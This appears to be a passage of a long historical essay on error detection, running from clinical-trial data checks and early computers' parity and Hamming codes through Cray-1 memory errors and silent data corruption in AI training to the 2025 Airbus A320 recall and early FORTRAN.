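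Catching many errors may not change a study's conclusion. *An in-depth report of quality control on Kato-Katz and data entry* (2020) examined four trials of a drug against intestinal worms. Double entry reduced typing errors but had little effect on the estimated infection rates or on how well the drug appeared to work. Errors may matter more in other studies. Garza and colleagues say that published error rates were often high enough that a study might need 20% more participants to compensate.

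Researchers now type most trial data directly into web-based systems, and Garza and colleagues expect these systems to rely more heavily on programmed checks. Their review stops in 2008, partly because later papers rarely reported how researchers collected the data or how many errors they found, so it can't show whether programmed checks have made up for the loss of a second typist.

### From every record to the riskiest ones

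Trials also use *source data verification*, which can catch errors made in the copying itself. A monitor working for the sponsor, usually a drug company, compares the trial's data with the hospital's own records. Sponsors often used to check every value this way.

In 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advised that comparing all the data from every patient visit might bring minimal benefit. IntuitionLabs (2026), a software vendor, reports that this guidance is still in force. The main international guideline for running trials, known as E6, has changed in the same direction. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which brings together drug regulators and companies, issued the first version in 1996. According to the CRC Toolkit, a site for trial staff, a 2016 addendum introduced *risk-based monitoring*, which means concentrating on the data and hospitals where errors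 would do the most harm.

The current version, E6(R3), applies this approach to the whole trial. It took effect in the European Union in July 2025 (The Front Room, *ICH E6(R3) Good Clinical Practice*), and the FDA published it that September (Galio, 2026, *ICH E6(R3) Unpacked*). The European Medicines Agency will apply a second annex from January 15, 2027. Under E6(R3), sponsors should match their checks to the risks and, where it makes sense, decide in advance how much error they will tolerate. Monitors can visit hospitals, work remotely, or compare data from all the hospitals centrally to look for unusual patterns.

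This decline differs from the one in IBM's example, where a computer took over much of the second operator's work. A program can flag an impossible blood pressure in a trial database, but it can't detect that 130 should have been 150 without access to the hospital's record. The case for the change is that most individual errors don't affect a trial's conclusions and that monitors have more useful things to do. It doesn't rest on evidence that copying from medical records has become accurate.

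Even checking every entry misses some errors. Garza and colleagues cite studies from other disciplines in which human inspectors made errors 16% to 30% of the time. But checking a sample can still reveal a hospital with a high error rate. If 657 fields in 10,000 are wrong, a random sample of 200 will contain about 13 errors on average, and a monitor who misses 30% of them will still find about nine. At a hospital with one-tenth of that error rate, the same monitor would find about one.

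## Early electronic computers that checked themselves, 1945 to 1964

Double keying and control totals mostly checked a machine's input and output. An electronic computer could also make errors during the calculation itself, in millions of steps that nobody saw. Van Ness's punch operator had 80,000 chances a day to make a mistake. UNIVAC I, which the US Census Bureau accepted in March 1951, did about 2,000 operations a second in one of its tests, so it had as many chances in 40 seconds. At one error per million operations, a hundredth of the operator's error rate in Van Ness's example, it would have made a mistake every eight or nine minutes.

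### How often the machines failed

Engineers at the University of Pennsylvania finished ENIAC in 1945. It used almost 18,000 vacuum tubes as switches. Its chief engineer, J. Presper Eckert, told Randall in *From ENIAC to Everyone* that these were ordinary tubes, bought off the shelf in lots of a thousand. A tube failed roughly every day or two, according to the Computer History Museum, and the maintenance team eventually learned to fix the problem in 15 minutes. Because ENIAC had so many tubes, this was only one failure per 50 to 100 years of tube operation.

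In December 1951, builders and users of ten large electronic computers shared their experiences at a conference in Philadelphia. The American Institute of Electrical Engineers (AIEE) published their papers in *Review of Electronic Digital Computers* (1952). Bell Labs, the telephone company's research arm, had also built computers from relays, which are switches moved by electromagnets. Hamming's *Error Detecting and Error Correcting Codes* (1950) gives a failure rate for two of these.

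| Machine | Parts | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| ENIAC | Almost 18,000 tubes | One tube every day or two |
| Two Bell Labs Model V computers | 8,900 relays | Two or three relay failures a day |
| UNIVAC I | About 5,000 tubes | Two tubes a week stopped a computation |
| ORDVAC (University of Illinois) | Up to 2,700 tubes | 190 tubes in 2,900 hours |
| EDSAC (University of Cambridge) | About 3,000 tubes | 18 tubes in 3,300 hours |

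These rates aren't strictly comparable, since the machines were of different ages and the engineers counted differently. UNIVAC's designers were also still maintaining it themselves. Samuel Alexander of the National Bureau of Standards warned the conference that the machine would probably never again get such "loving care".

Over a year, Alexander's own machine, SEAC, lost 30% of the time set aside for solving problems. Tubes caused only 5% of the trouble, while input and output equipment, mostly an electric typewriter and its circuits, caused 36%. Another 34% had unknown or miscellaneous causes, and many of these faults were intermittent. UNIVAC also had an intermittent fault, where reading from the memory sometimes erased it. The fault lasted seconds or minutes at a time, and after one attempted repair it vanished for perhaps a week. The engineers eventually traced it to a single tube.

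Ralph Slutz, who worked on SEAC, explained why a low error rate could be misleading. A computer that handled a million pulses a second and lost one every second would be wrong only 0.0001% of the time, but it would be almost useless, because no calculation longer than a second would come out right.

### Test problems and second runs

One way to find a faulty machine was to give it problems whose answers were easy to verify. ORDVAC's test program generated 352 pseudo-random numbers and multiplied and divided neighboring pairs. It did each multiplication in both orders and compared the results, and it checked each division by multiplying back. It then copied the numbers to new places in memory and checked the copies. The program once ran for 12 hours before a single digit in memory changed and the test failed.

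Engineers also tested machines under worse conditions than normal. At SEAC they slightly weakened every pulse in the machine, so that a part near the end of its life would fail during maintenance instead of during someone's calculation. In a year they rejected 410 tubes of the main type through this method or individual tests, and only seven failed during scheduled problem time.

A test shows that the machine was working when the test ended, but earlier results could still be wrong, because a fault that lasts a few seconds may never coincide with a test. Users could therefore run the real problem twice and compare the answers, but this doubled the cost, and SEAC's initial charge was $80 per hour of good computation. A second run was also a poor check for a permanent fault unless it used different steps, as ORDVAC's test did by multiplying in the opposite order.

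Programmers could also build such checks into their own work. The UNIVAC team once multiplied three matrices, then repeated the calculation with the multiplications in a different sequence, and the results agreed to within two units in the eleventh place. Eckert, Weiner and colleagues (1951) say in *The UNIVAC system* that they included no other mathematical checks because the machine's own checks made them "completely unnecessary". Programmers had begun to leave checks out of their programs because engineers had built them into the hardware.

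### Number codes with unused combinations

Bell Labs' relay computers stored each decimal digit in a code that made most failures detectable. In this *bi-quinary* code, one relay in a group of two is on to represent 0 or 5, and one in a group of five is on to represent 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4. The digit 7 is 5 + 2, so the relays for 5 and 2 are on. If the relay for 2 fails to close, its group has no relay on. If another relay in that group sticks closed, the group has two on. Neither pattern represents a digit, so the machine stops.

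Seven relays can form 128 patterns, but the code uses only ten of them, so any of the other 118 indicates an error. An error goes undetected only if it turns one valid pattern into another, for example if the relay for 2 fails to close and the relay for 3 closes by mistake.

E. G. Andrews of Bell Labs told the conference that the Model III of 1944 and its successors stopped after any single failure and most combinations of failures. Users had reported only two wrong results caused by machine faults, both from the same laboratory, and Bell Labs hadn't analyzed either one. Andrews suggested leaving them on the record because people might find two errors more believable than none.

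### Parity and the double flip

An electronic computer could make a similar check with one extra bit. UNIVAC represented each letter or digit by six bits, and its designers added a seventh, the *parity bit*, chosen to make the total number of ones odd. A circuit counted the ones whenever a character passed through it. For example, the six bits 100100 contain two ones, so the parity bit is 1.

| What happened | Six bits | Parity bit | Number of ones | Result |
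|---|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 100100 | 1 | 3 | Accepted |
| Third bit flipped | 10**1**100 | 1 | 4 | Rejected |
| Third and fifth bits flipped | 10**1**1**1**0 | 1 | 5 | Accepted |

Flipping any one bit changes the count of 1s from odd to even. A second flip changes it back, so the check misses any even number of flips.

If each bit had an independent one-in-a-million chance of flipping, seven characters in a million would contain a single flip, and only about 21 in a trillion would contain two. But UNIVAC's magnetic tape carried the bits of each character side by side, so one flaw in the tape could damage neighboring bits of the same character. The makers inspected every reel in advance and punched out the bad spots.

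Parity also gets weaker as the group of bits gets longer. Hamming pointed out that a group long enough to contain one error on average has a 37% chance of having no errors and an 18% chance of having exactly two, which parity would miss.

UNIVAC's designers used parity on the tapes and in the memory. Every five seconds, the machine paused and sent its entire memory through the parity checker. This took 52 milliseconds, or about 1% of the machine's time, far less than running everything twice would have taken.

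### Two sets of arithmetic circuits

Parity can't check addition, because the sum is a new number that has no parity bit yet. UNIVAC's designers therefore duplicated the main arithmetic circuits, including the adder and the registers that held the numbers. Both sets did each calculation at the same time, and the machine stopped if their results differed.

This resembles Maskelyne's use of two computers and a comparer. A tube burning out in one adder did not affect the tube in the other, so these failures were largely independent. But the adders would have shared any design fault, and UNIVAC did have design faults. In one case, a tape ran off its reel because a multiplication and a backward tape reading had overloaded a shared timing signal, which happened only when the two operations coincided.

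The duplicate circuits took up space and added components that could themselves fail. The designers told the AIEE conference that the circuits were well worth these drawbacks, partly because a disagreement between duplicates helped engineers find the fault. They said the faith anyone could place in an unchecked computer of UNIVAC's size was "exceedingly low".

The Census Bureau's experience supported them. After about eight months of use, its staff couldn't identify any wrong answer that was definitely caused by the equipment. This doesn't prove there were none, because an undetected error would have looked like any other result. But the machine had failed often enough that a lack of checks would have mattered.

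The Bureau analyzed its log for parts of the period from June to October 1951. During those parts, staff tried to tally 1,668 reels of census data and succeeded with 945. Equipment faults caused 569 of the failures, and staff mistakes, such as feeding in cards upside down, caused 131. The Bureau thought most of the equipment failures came from the device that copied punched cards onto tape. A full reel held about a million characters, so even an average of one error per million characters would have spoiled most full reels.

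The Bureau estimated that UNIVAC had been useful for between 28% and 59% of the total time. Its staff wrote a program to copy the good parts of bad reels and let the operator replace the rest, but this saved only about 10% of the time needed to remake the reels. The built-in checks kept wrong figures out of the census but caused many interruptions.

### Hamming's code

Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Labs, ran into the same problem with relay computers. According to MacTutor, a history of mathematics website, he set up a long calculation one Friday in 1947 to run over the weekend, and on Monday found that an error had stopped it early on. The machine had detected the error, and he reasoned that it should also be possible to work out where the error was.

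Hamming compared the computer with a telephone exchange. A fault in an exchange may give one caller a wrong number while everyone else's calls go through. A long calculation uses the same equipment repeatedly, so a single undetected failure can spoil everything that follows. A detected failure stopped the work until someone repaired it, and at night or on weekends often nobody was there to do so. The relay computers could abandon a problem and start another, but the first problem remained unfinished.

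Hamming's solution used several parity bits, each covering a different set of positions. In a word with four data bits and three check bits, the three checks can pass or fail in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways, which is just enough to identify an error in any of the seven positions or to show that there is none.

The check bits go in positions 1, 2 and 4, and the data in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7. Each position belongs to the checks whose numbers add up to it. Position 5 belongs to checks 1 and 4, for example, and position 7 to all three. In this code, each check requires an even number of ones among its positions.

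To store the number 12, which is 1100 in binary, the machine puts 1, 1, 0 and 0 in the data positions. Check 1 covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7. Positions 3 and 5 already contain two ones, so position 1 gets a 0. Positions 2 and 4 each get a 1 by the same method, and the complete word is 0111100.

Now suppose the fifth bit flips, giving 0111000. The machine repeats the checks:

| Check | Positions covered | Bits found | Number of ones | Result |
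|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | Fails |
| 2 | 2, 3, 6, 7 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2 | Passes |
| 4 | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | Fails |

Checks 1 and 4 fail, and 1 + 4 = 5, so the error is in position 5. Changing that bit back to 1 restores the correct word, and the calculation can continue.

Two errors do more harm with this code than with simple parity. If the fifth and sixth bits both flip, checks 1 and 2 fail, which points to position 3. The machine then "corrects" that bit, which was right, and gets 0101010, the valid word for 2, so it carries on with 2 instead of 12.

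Hamming therefore described a version with an eighth bit that covers the whole word. A single error makes this overall check fail. With two errors, the overall check passes but at least one of the others fails, so the machine can detect the errors but not locate them, and it can stop.

Three check bits for four data bits is a large overhead, but the proportion falls in longer words. With k check bits there are 2ᵏ possible outcomes, enough to locate a single error only if there is one for each position and one for no error. For 64 data bits, seven check bits are enough, or eight with the overall check. Hamming admitted that very little was known about the economics. He expected people to use the codes first in extreme conditions, such as long unattended runs or large systems that a single failure would bring down. Andrews told the 1951 conference that, as far as anyone knew, no computer had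 yet used the idea.

### Reliable results from unreliable parts

John von Neumann was a mathematician whose plans shaped many early computers. His 1945 design for a computer called EDVAC included a section on checking and correcting malfunctions automatically. Shannon (1958) recalls in *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory* that von Neumann spent much of the end of his life on the theory of automata. In lectures he gave in 1952 and published in 1956, von Neumann asked whether a machine could be much more reliable than its parts.

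His basic method was to use three copies of a part and accept the answer that at least two of them gave. If each copy fails with probability p, independently of the others, the majority is wrong with probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³

The first term covers exactly two failures and the second covers three. If each part fails once in 1,000 operations, the majority is wrong about three times in a million. Unlike UNIVAC's pair of adders, three copies also let the work continue, because the machine can use the majority's answer.

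But the device that counts the votes can fail too. If it is wrong once in 1,000 operations, the final answer will be wrong about that often, however good the three copies are. Von Neumann proposed replacing each wire with a large bundle of wires carrying the same signal, and taking the state of most of the wires as the message. Many small majority devices, each with its own chance of failing, would repeatedly correct the wires that disagreed, so the result did not depend on any single device. The devices still had to be fairly reliable, because with three-way votes, a majority device that failed more than one time in six would add errors faster than voting could remove them.

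The method needed an enormous number of parts. Von Neumann considered a machine with 2,500 tubes, in which each basic device failed once in 200 operations. To run for eight hours between errors, it would need about 14,000 copies of everything. Real tubes failed far less often, so the example showed what was possible in principle and was not a plan for a computer.

The result depends on the parts failing independently. If one failure in ten comes from something that affects all three copies, such as a drop in the power supply, all three will be wrong together once in 10,000 operations. Voting will then reduce errors only about tenfold instead of more than 300-fold. Adding more copies won't help with the shared failures. Voting also won't remove a design fault that every copy contains, and Knight and Leveson later found that even separately written programs can fail together.

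### Why some makers left checks out

Eckert's team and Bell Labs tried to check nearly everything. Their customers wanted results they could rely on without redoing the work, and Bell Labs' customers also ran their machines unattended. Andrews added that checking made repairs easier because the machine stopped at the moment of failure. The people who maintained the relay computers had the same training as telephone switch repairers, and he said the job didn't require engineers.

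UNIVAC's checks were also a response to doubts that such a large machine could work at all. Some analysts had predicted from tube failure rates that it would be out of service most of the time, according to the VIP Club, a group for current and former employees of the companies that succeeded UNIVAC's maker.

ORDVAC, by contrast, had one set of arithmetic circuits, and all 40 bits of each word in its memory held data. Herman Goldstine, who introduced its designers' paper, said that binary machines avoided a certain wastefulness. Four binary devices can represent 16 states, but a decimal machine uses only ten of them. Bell Labs machines had many more spare states and used them to detect errors. In ORDVAC's memory every pattern was a valid word, so a flipped bit produced a different number. ORDVAC would not have detected the change that ended the 12-hour test if it had happened in an ordinary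 calculation.

ORDVAC's designers did build in some checks. Its control circuits waited for evidence that one step had finished before starting the next, and if a step failed, the machine hung. The designers accepted that these waits slowed the machine because they protected the order of operations, but they relied on test programs to show that the arithmetic and memory were working.

At Cambridge, working machine time was scarce. Maurice Wilkes, who led the EDSAC project, said it was always hard to decide whether to improve the machine's reliability or keep it running for its users. His team had mostly favored the users, who were learning what a fast computer could do. EDSAC had no organized routine for testing or preventive maintenance, though Wilkes said a new machine should have both. The laboratory did keep double keying for its program tapes.

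SEAC's builders wanted a modest computer as soon as possible, because the commercial machines that the Bureau of Standards was waiting for were years away. Slutz argued that parts didn't need to last for thousands of hours if engineers could predict which ones would fail before the next maintenance period. Under the cost rule, replacing weak parts in advance reduces p, whereas a built-in check raises d. But replacement doesn't protect against a fault that nobody predicted.

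None of the checks covered the instructions or the data. The Census Bureau's first tallying program contained mistakes that took about a week to fix, and comparing the results of two identical adders would not have revealed them, because both adders would have carried out the same wrong instructions. People typing program instructions directly onto UNIVAC's tape got about one character in 720 wrong, even after the Bureau told them to be extremely careful.

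Full checking remained a selling point for some large machines. In *UNIVAC LARC* (1961), part of a survey of computers by BRL, a US Army laboratory, the manufacturer lists automatic checking of all data transfers and arithmetic for this scientific computer. In 1964 Control Data delivered the CDC 6600, then the world's fastest computer, without even a parity bit in its main memory.

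## How memory checks were dropped and restored, 1964 to 2026

The CDC 6600 could manage without parity because its main memory hardly ever failed. This was *magnetic core* memory, which stored each bit in a tiny magnetic ring with wires threaded through it. Miya (1998), in *What IS a super*, a guide for an online supercomputing forum, relays one user's recollection that an RCA computer with core memory crashed from parity errors three times in four years, once after a friend hit the emergency power switch.

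Parity would also have been awkward to add. Thornton's *Design of a Computer* (1970) describes a memory built from standard units, each holding 4,096 words of 12 bits. Five units together made up the 60-bit word, leaving no spare bit for parity. Adding a sixth unit to supply one parity bit per word would have made the memory 20% bigger.

Seymour Cray, who designed the machine, is supposed to have said that "parity is for farmers". The remark has no known original source. *Parity is for farmers*, a mailing-list message, dates it to between the 6600 and its successor, the CDC 7600, and notes a possible pun, since "parity" was also a US policy of propping up farm prices. According to the message, Cray preferred to run a test program now and then because this used less computing power than parity did.

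The 7600 had parity, and according to the same message, Cray conceded that "farmers buy computers too". Koning (2018), in *Old core memory system*, quotes a recollection that repeatedly using the same area of the 7600's core memory could overheat it and cause parity errors, so the machine had a circuit to slow such programs down.

### The first Cray-1

In 1976 Cray's new company lent its first computer, the Cray-1, to the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico for a free six-month trial. Its memory used chips instead of magnetic cores. It held 524,288 words of 64 bits, each with a parity bit, or about 34 million bits altogether (Keller 1976, *CRAY-I Evaluation*).

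The laboratory wanted at least four hours between failures, on average, over 20 working days. To measure this, its staff ran a program that solved systems of up to 705 equations. The answers were all known to be close to 1, so a wrong answer would show up even if no circuit had detected an error. The program recorded 170 failures, of which 152 were memory parity errors and 16 were in the arithmetic circuits. According to Miya's guide, the Cray-1 had no parity checking in its processor, so in ordinary work some of the 16 arithmetic failures might have produced wrong results that nobody noticed.

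The memory errors puzzled the engineers. They replaced the faulty module in the 12 cases where they could make it fail again. They couldn't reproduce the other errors, and tests found no difference between modules that had failed once and modules that had never failed.

More than 30 years later, Normand, Wert and colleagues (2010), in *First Record of Single Event Upset on the Ground, Cray-1 Computer Memory*, proposed cosmic rays as the explanation. Cosmic rays produce neutrons when they hit the atmosphere. If a neutron strikes an atom in a chip, the fragments can leave enough electric charge to flip a stored bit. This doesn't damage the chip, so it passes every later test. Los Alamos gets about six times as many of these neutrons as New York City because it is over 7,000 feet up, where there is less air to stop them.

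Their evidence was that the Cray-1's error rate per bit roughly matched the rates measured for similar chips. But their draft used 75 million bits and 910 hours of running time, which gives one error every six hours. According to Keller's report, the machine had less than half that much memory, and the test program ran five days a week, not seven, which makes about 650 hours and one error every 4.3 hours. The corrected rate per bit is about three times as high, at the top of the range for similar chips, so neutrons are still a plausible cause of most of the errors. The draft did not yet include neutron tests on the Cray-1's own type of chip.

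People who were involved remember far more frequent errors. According to Miya's guide, the machine failed every 20 minutes, and Baskett (1984), in *MTBF of Cray-1's (history)*, recalls a parity error about every 30 minutes under memory tests. Those tests may have been harsher than Keller's program. Parity reveals a flipped bit only when the computer reads that word, so a test that keeps reading the whole memory finds flips that another program might overwrite before reading. But Keller's program also used the memory heavily, at about 61% of its maximum rate, so harsher tests probably don't explain all of the eightfold difference. Baskett called his account "vaguely remembered", and his figure for the memory's size is twice Keller's. Keller's log is better evidence because it dates from the time of the trial.

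Keller estimated that error correction would have made failures five to nine times rarer. Cray Research had already built its second machine but never delivered it, and put an error-correcting code in the third. Baskett says the code lengthened each memory access from ten cycles to eleven. In memory tests, the third machine ran for about six hours between double-bit errors, which the code could detect but not correct.

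The code also kept a record of every bit it corrected. Baskett wrote a program that turned this log into a list of chips, sorted by number of corrections. Some chips produced many errors for a while and then apparently recovered, which a random neutron hit wouldn't explain. Engineers began using the list to replace weak chips during weekly maintenance, and by 1978 the machine ran for one or two weeks between failures.

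### Fewer errors per bit, but more bits

If a computer today had 16 gigabytes of memory with the first Cray-1's error rate per bit, it would have about 900 errors an hour at Los Alamos, or one every four seconds. In New York it might have 150 an hour. Sixteen gigabytes is about 4,000 times the Cray-1's memory, so the rate per bit would have to fall 4,000-fold to get back to one error every four hours.

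Los Alamos ran into this problem again in 2002 with a supercomputer called Q. According to figures from Normand and colleagues, the chips in its *cache*, a small fast memory close to the processor, were at least 300 times less sensitive to neutrons per bit than the Cray-1's. But Q had so many chips that it averaged 24 cache parity errors a week. The cache could detect these errors but not correct them, so each one crashed one of the machine's 2,048 nodes. Researchers tested the same hardware in a neutron beam and estimated that neutrons alone would cause 17 to 23 errors a week.

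### Parity disappears from personal computers

Meanwhile, personal computer makers were removing parity checking. Parity usually needed one extra bit for every eight, so buyers paid for an eighth more memory.

Engineers argued about whether memory checks were worth the money. Jewett (1991), in *parity is for farmers*, an online discussion, reported on about 20 computers at HP Labs that had error correction and so counted their errors. Those with older chips averaged one error per 400 *megabyte-months*, so a computer with 16 megabytes would average 25 months between errors. Those with newer chips, which each held four times as much, averaged one per 100 megabyte-months, so a computer with 32 megabytes would average about four errors a year.

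Jewett's colleagues designed circuits, and a crash could destroy two days of unsaved work, worth at least several hundred dollars. At $300 each, four crashes a year would cost $1,200 per computer. Jewett concluded that the department needed error correction, because parity turns every error into a crash. Another participant had seen one or two errors a year in 24 megabytes, a rate between Jewett's two, but thought parity was "amply sufficient" for most purposes. They disagreed mainly about the cost of a crash.

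By 1995 people were arguing about whether memory needed any check at all. Woods (1995), in *ASUS P55TP4 motherboard experiences*, thought memory had become so reliable that parity might not be worth having. John Nemeth, who repaired computers, answered that memory does fail, and refused to buy any of the new circuit boards that didn't support parity. Woods replied that parity in the memory would still leave the processor and the connections between parts unchecked. Woods also cited the Cray-1 as a precedent, wrongly saying that it had done without parity.

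He also described a faulty network card that had corrupted files despite several checks. Each packet of data carried a *checksum*, a number computed from its contents, but the receiving computer skipped the check if that number was zero. Woods suspected that the card had been sending zeros, in which case the fault that corrupted the data also turned off the check.

Leaving out parity was easy to justify for a home user. At Jewett's higher rate, a computer with 8 megabytes running four hours a day would have about one memory error every six years. With parity, the computer would stop and report the error. Without it, the error might change a pixel or a digit in a spreadsheet, or crash a program in a way that looked like a software bug, so removing the check could make a computer seem more reliable.

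### Who could count the errors

In these cases, checks disappeared where users couldn't see the errors and stayed or became stronger where someone counted them. Los Alamos counted 152 errors using parity, and the next machine had error correction. HP's engineers also had a count and insisted on error correction. Home users had no count, and their computers lost even parity.

The CDC 6600 fits this pattern less well. Its users couldn't count memory errors either, but core memory was reliable enough that leaving out parity may well have been right under the cost rule. Organizations that count errors also tend to have more at stake. Los Alamos and HP had expensive work to lose, and might have wanted better checks even without exact figures.

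The owner of the home computer described above would see an error every six years, but a company with 100,000 of them would see more than 40 a day. Companies with large fleets of servers were therefore well placed to measure how often memory really failed, and in 2009 Schroeder and colleagues published a large study of memory errors in Google's servers.

Error counts can still mislead. Sridharan, DeBardeleben and colleagues, in *Memory Errors in Modern Systems* (2015), criticize the Google study and several others for counting errors instead of *faults*, the underlying causes. Suppose one server has a permanently stuck bit, and its log shows 10,000 corrected errors because a program keeps reading that bit. Another server has ten errors from ten separate particle strikes. The first server has a thousand times as many errors but only one fault, which replacing one chip would fix.

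Sridharan and colleagues counted faults in two supercomputers, one near sea level in Oakland and one at Los Alamos. Altitude raised the fault rate for some manufacturers' chips but not others. In the Oakland machine, about 79% of memory faults affected a single bit, and most of the others affected several bits in the same chip. The common correcting code repairs one flipped bit in a word and detects two, so it can fail when a faulty chip damages several bits of the same word.

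They estimated that with this code, each chip could have as many as 20 undetected errors per billion hours of operation. The Oakland machine had about 1.7 million memory chips, so that rate would mean an undetected error roughly every 29 hours. Both supercomputers used stronger codes designed to handle the failure of a whole chip. Newer memory standards had also added parity to the signals that specify which data a chip should fetch, and this check was catching a substantial number of errors. People who ran large machines were still adding memory checks long after home users had lost them.

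### Processors that calculate wrongly

Parity and error-correcting codes protect stored data but not arithmetic, so UNIVAC had two sets of arithmetic circuits. Most later processors had only one set, and a fault in it could cause *silent data corruption*, a wrong result with no error reported.

In 2021 Google engineers published a paper on this problem, *Cores that don't count*, and Meta reported it too. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) cites both, along with a later report from Alibaba. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) gives a secondhand figure of about one affected machine in 1,000 in Meta's fleet. At that rate, a company with 100,000 machines could expect about 100 bad ones, while someone with one computer would probably never encounter the problem, and would have nothing to compare the wrong answer with if they did.

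Storage can also corrupt data without reporting an error. The same paper describes a six-month test in 2007 at CERN, the European physics laboratory. CERN wrote about 97 petabytes of data on 3,000 machines and found 128 megabytes permanently corrupted. That is only about one byte in a billion, but CERN would not have known which bytes were wrong without checking.

### Silent errors in AI training

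Training a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, makes silent corruption more harmful. Thousands of processors called GPUs work together for weeks, and every step starts from the results of the one before, as in the long calculations that worried Hamming. *TrainSDC* (2026) explains that some errors fade as training continues, while others cause lasting damage. The size of the first error is a poor guide to the harm it does. The damage may appear much later, or it may stay hidden and make the finished model worse.

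Checking for obviously invalid results isn't enough to catch every GPU fault. *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (2026) points out that a permanent GPU fault can distort a model without producing invalid numbers or an unusual change in the error score that training tries to reduce.

Companies have nonetheless begun to count these errors. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports that Meta blamed silent corruption for six interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs, and that Google estimated one such event every week or two while training Gemini. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports that silent corruption and other numerical errors caused 37 interruptions, or 5.5% of the total, in a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. Staff often had to investigate these interruptions by hand.

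The best figures may come from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, which used a checker called AEGIS during real training. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* reports 18 incidents of silent corruption in 35 million GPU-hours, or one per 1.9 million. Meta's six interruptions amount to one per 3.5 million GPU-hours. The rates are surprisingly close, given that the companies used different methods and Meta's number includes only errors that interrupted training.

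One error in 1.9 million hours would be negligible for a single GPU, which would take more than 200 years to run that long. A cluster of 16,000 GPUs accumulates that many GPU-hours in five days.

AEGIS looks for signs of corruption with a test that needs little compute, and runs a more thorough one only when it finds them. The checks slowed training by 0.86%, using about 300,000 GPU-hours in total, or 17,000 for each incident found. That is about an hour's work for a cluster of 16,000 GPUs. Under the cost rule, the check is worthwhile if an undetected incident would waste more than an hour of the cluster's time on average. An undetected error can spoil days of training, so the check is probably worthwhile.

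Checking by repetition now also takes less extra computation. To save memory, training programs often discard intermediate results and recalculate them later. *SpareTrain*, by Park, Kim and colleagues, uses this repeated work, along with idle time, to run every operation twice and compare the results. In tests on up to 32 GPUs, training took 3% to 14% more computation than it did with no protection. At ByteDance's rate of incidents, a 16,000-GPU cluster would spend about four to 17 hours on the extra computation per incident.

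Meta uses repetition and voting to find silent corruption in its AMD GPUs. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) describes how Meta replays training steps and looks for any that give a different result the second time. The GPUs in the suspect machine then all do the same calculation, and the system removes the machine from service if one GPU's result differs from all the others. Meta also runs this check on machines before they join the training pool, and at that stage it finds more than twice as much silent corruption as the manufacturer's tool. Like von Neumann's majority vote, the check can expose one bad part but not a design fault that all the parts share.

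Some chips produce more of these errors than others. ByteDance traced its 18 incidents to 13 faulty GPUs. Error correction and parity protect only some parts of AI hardware, according to *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics*, and finding an affected machine usually takes extensive tests. Some machines begin to make silent errors only as they age, so testing them once, when they are new, isn't enough. Baskett's weak Cray-1 chips had likewise been found only because someone kept a running count.

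AI training therefore supports the idea that counting errors keeps checks in place, but companies can count only the errors they detect. *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* argues that the most damaging corruption is "the kind that is never counted".

### The Airbus recall of 2025

On October 30, 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down near Tampa. The autopilot corrected the movement after four or five seconds, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French air accident investigator, BEA. The preliminary US report, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset*, recorded a loss of about 100 feet of altitude and minor injuries to 18 passengers and four crew members.

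After analyzing a recent event, Airbus (2025) announced on November 28 that "intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls" and told airlines to install the available software or hardware protection immediately. Industry sources said this affected about 6,000 planes, more than half of the A320 family in service, according to The National's *Airbus issues major A320 recall after flight-control incident* (2025). European regulators ordered airlines to replace one version of a flight computer, the ELAC B L104, before each plane's next flight, according to AirlineGeeks' *A320 Fleet Hit With Emergency Flight-Control Directive*. This computer controls the surfaces that tilt the plane up, down and sideways.

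Radiation is a less certain cause of the JetBlue incident. Visual Approach's *A320 groundings there was no solar flare* found that solar activity was unusually low that day and in the week before. That counts against a solar storm, but cosmic rays can flip bits on quiet days too, as they probably did at Los Alamos. BEA says the plunge likely happened while control was switching from one flight computer to another. BEA's notice doesn't mention radiation, but it is preliminary, and corrupted data could be one reason for such a switch.

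This failure was obvious without a count of errors. One incident with 22 minor injuries grounded thousands of planes until airlines had made the change, whereas a flipped bit in a home computer might go unnoticed for years. According to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*, three passengers have sued JetBlue, Airbus and Thales, the maker of the flight computer, alleging that JetBlue already knew of a recurring autopilot problem across its fleet. If they are right, the airline had seen earlier errors, but those errors did not lead to a recall until people were hurt.

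## Trust in software and the removal of safeguards, 1957 to 2011

Running a calculation twice can reveal a flipped bit but not a mistake in the program, because the second run repeats the mistake, even on another machine. Error-correcting memory does not catch such mistakes either, because it preserves the instructions as they were written, including the wrong ones.

Programs don't wear out, but a faulty one may give right answers for years until an unusual input triggers the fault. A long record without errors may only mean that nobody has entered such an input yet.

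### What FORTRAN's users checked

A compiler translates human-readable formulas and commands into instructions for a machine. Haldar's *When Compilers Were the 'AI' That Scared Programmers* compares compilers with today's AI coding tools. IBM began distributing its FORTRAN compiler for the 704 computer in April 1957. Its users no longer had to write the machine's instructions themselves, so they had to decide whether to read the ones the compiler produced.

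John Backus, who led the project, recalled in a 1978 talk, printed as *Transcript of Presentation*, that customers especially doubted that compiled programs would run as fast as handwritten ones. His team therefore made the compiler rearrange programs heavily to save instructions. The results were often so strange that the team thought the compiler had made an error, until they studied the program carefully and saw that it was correct.

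*A technological review of the FORTRAN I compiler* (Allen, 1982) reports that some users had the same reaction. In one of its examples, a programmer copied a ten-by-ten table with one loop inside another, and the compiler turned the two loops into one that copied all 100 numbers in sequence.

The compiler's makers and at least some users read its output, but other accounts suggest that many users never made a habit of it. In remarks printed in *Transcript of Question and Answer Section*, George Ryckman of General Motors described a typical session. The programmer took the compiled cards from the punch, put them straight into the card reader, pushed "GO" and hoped.

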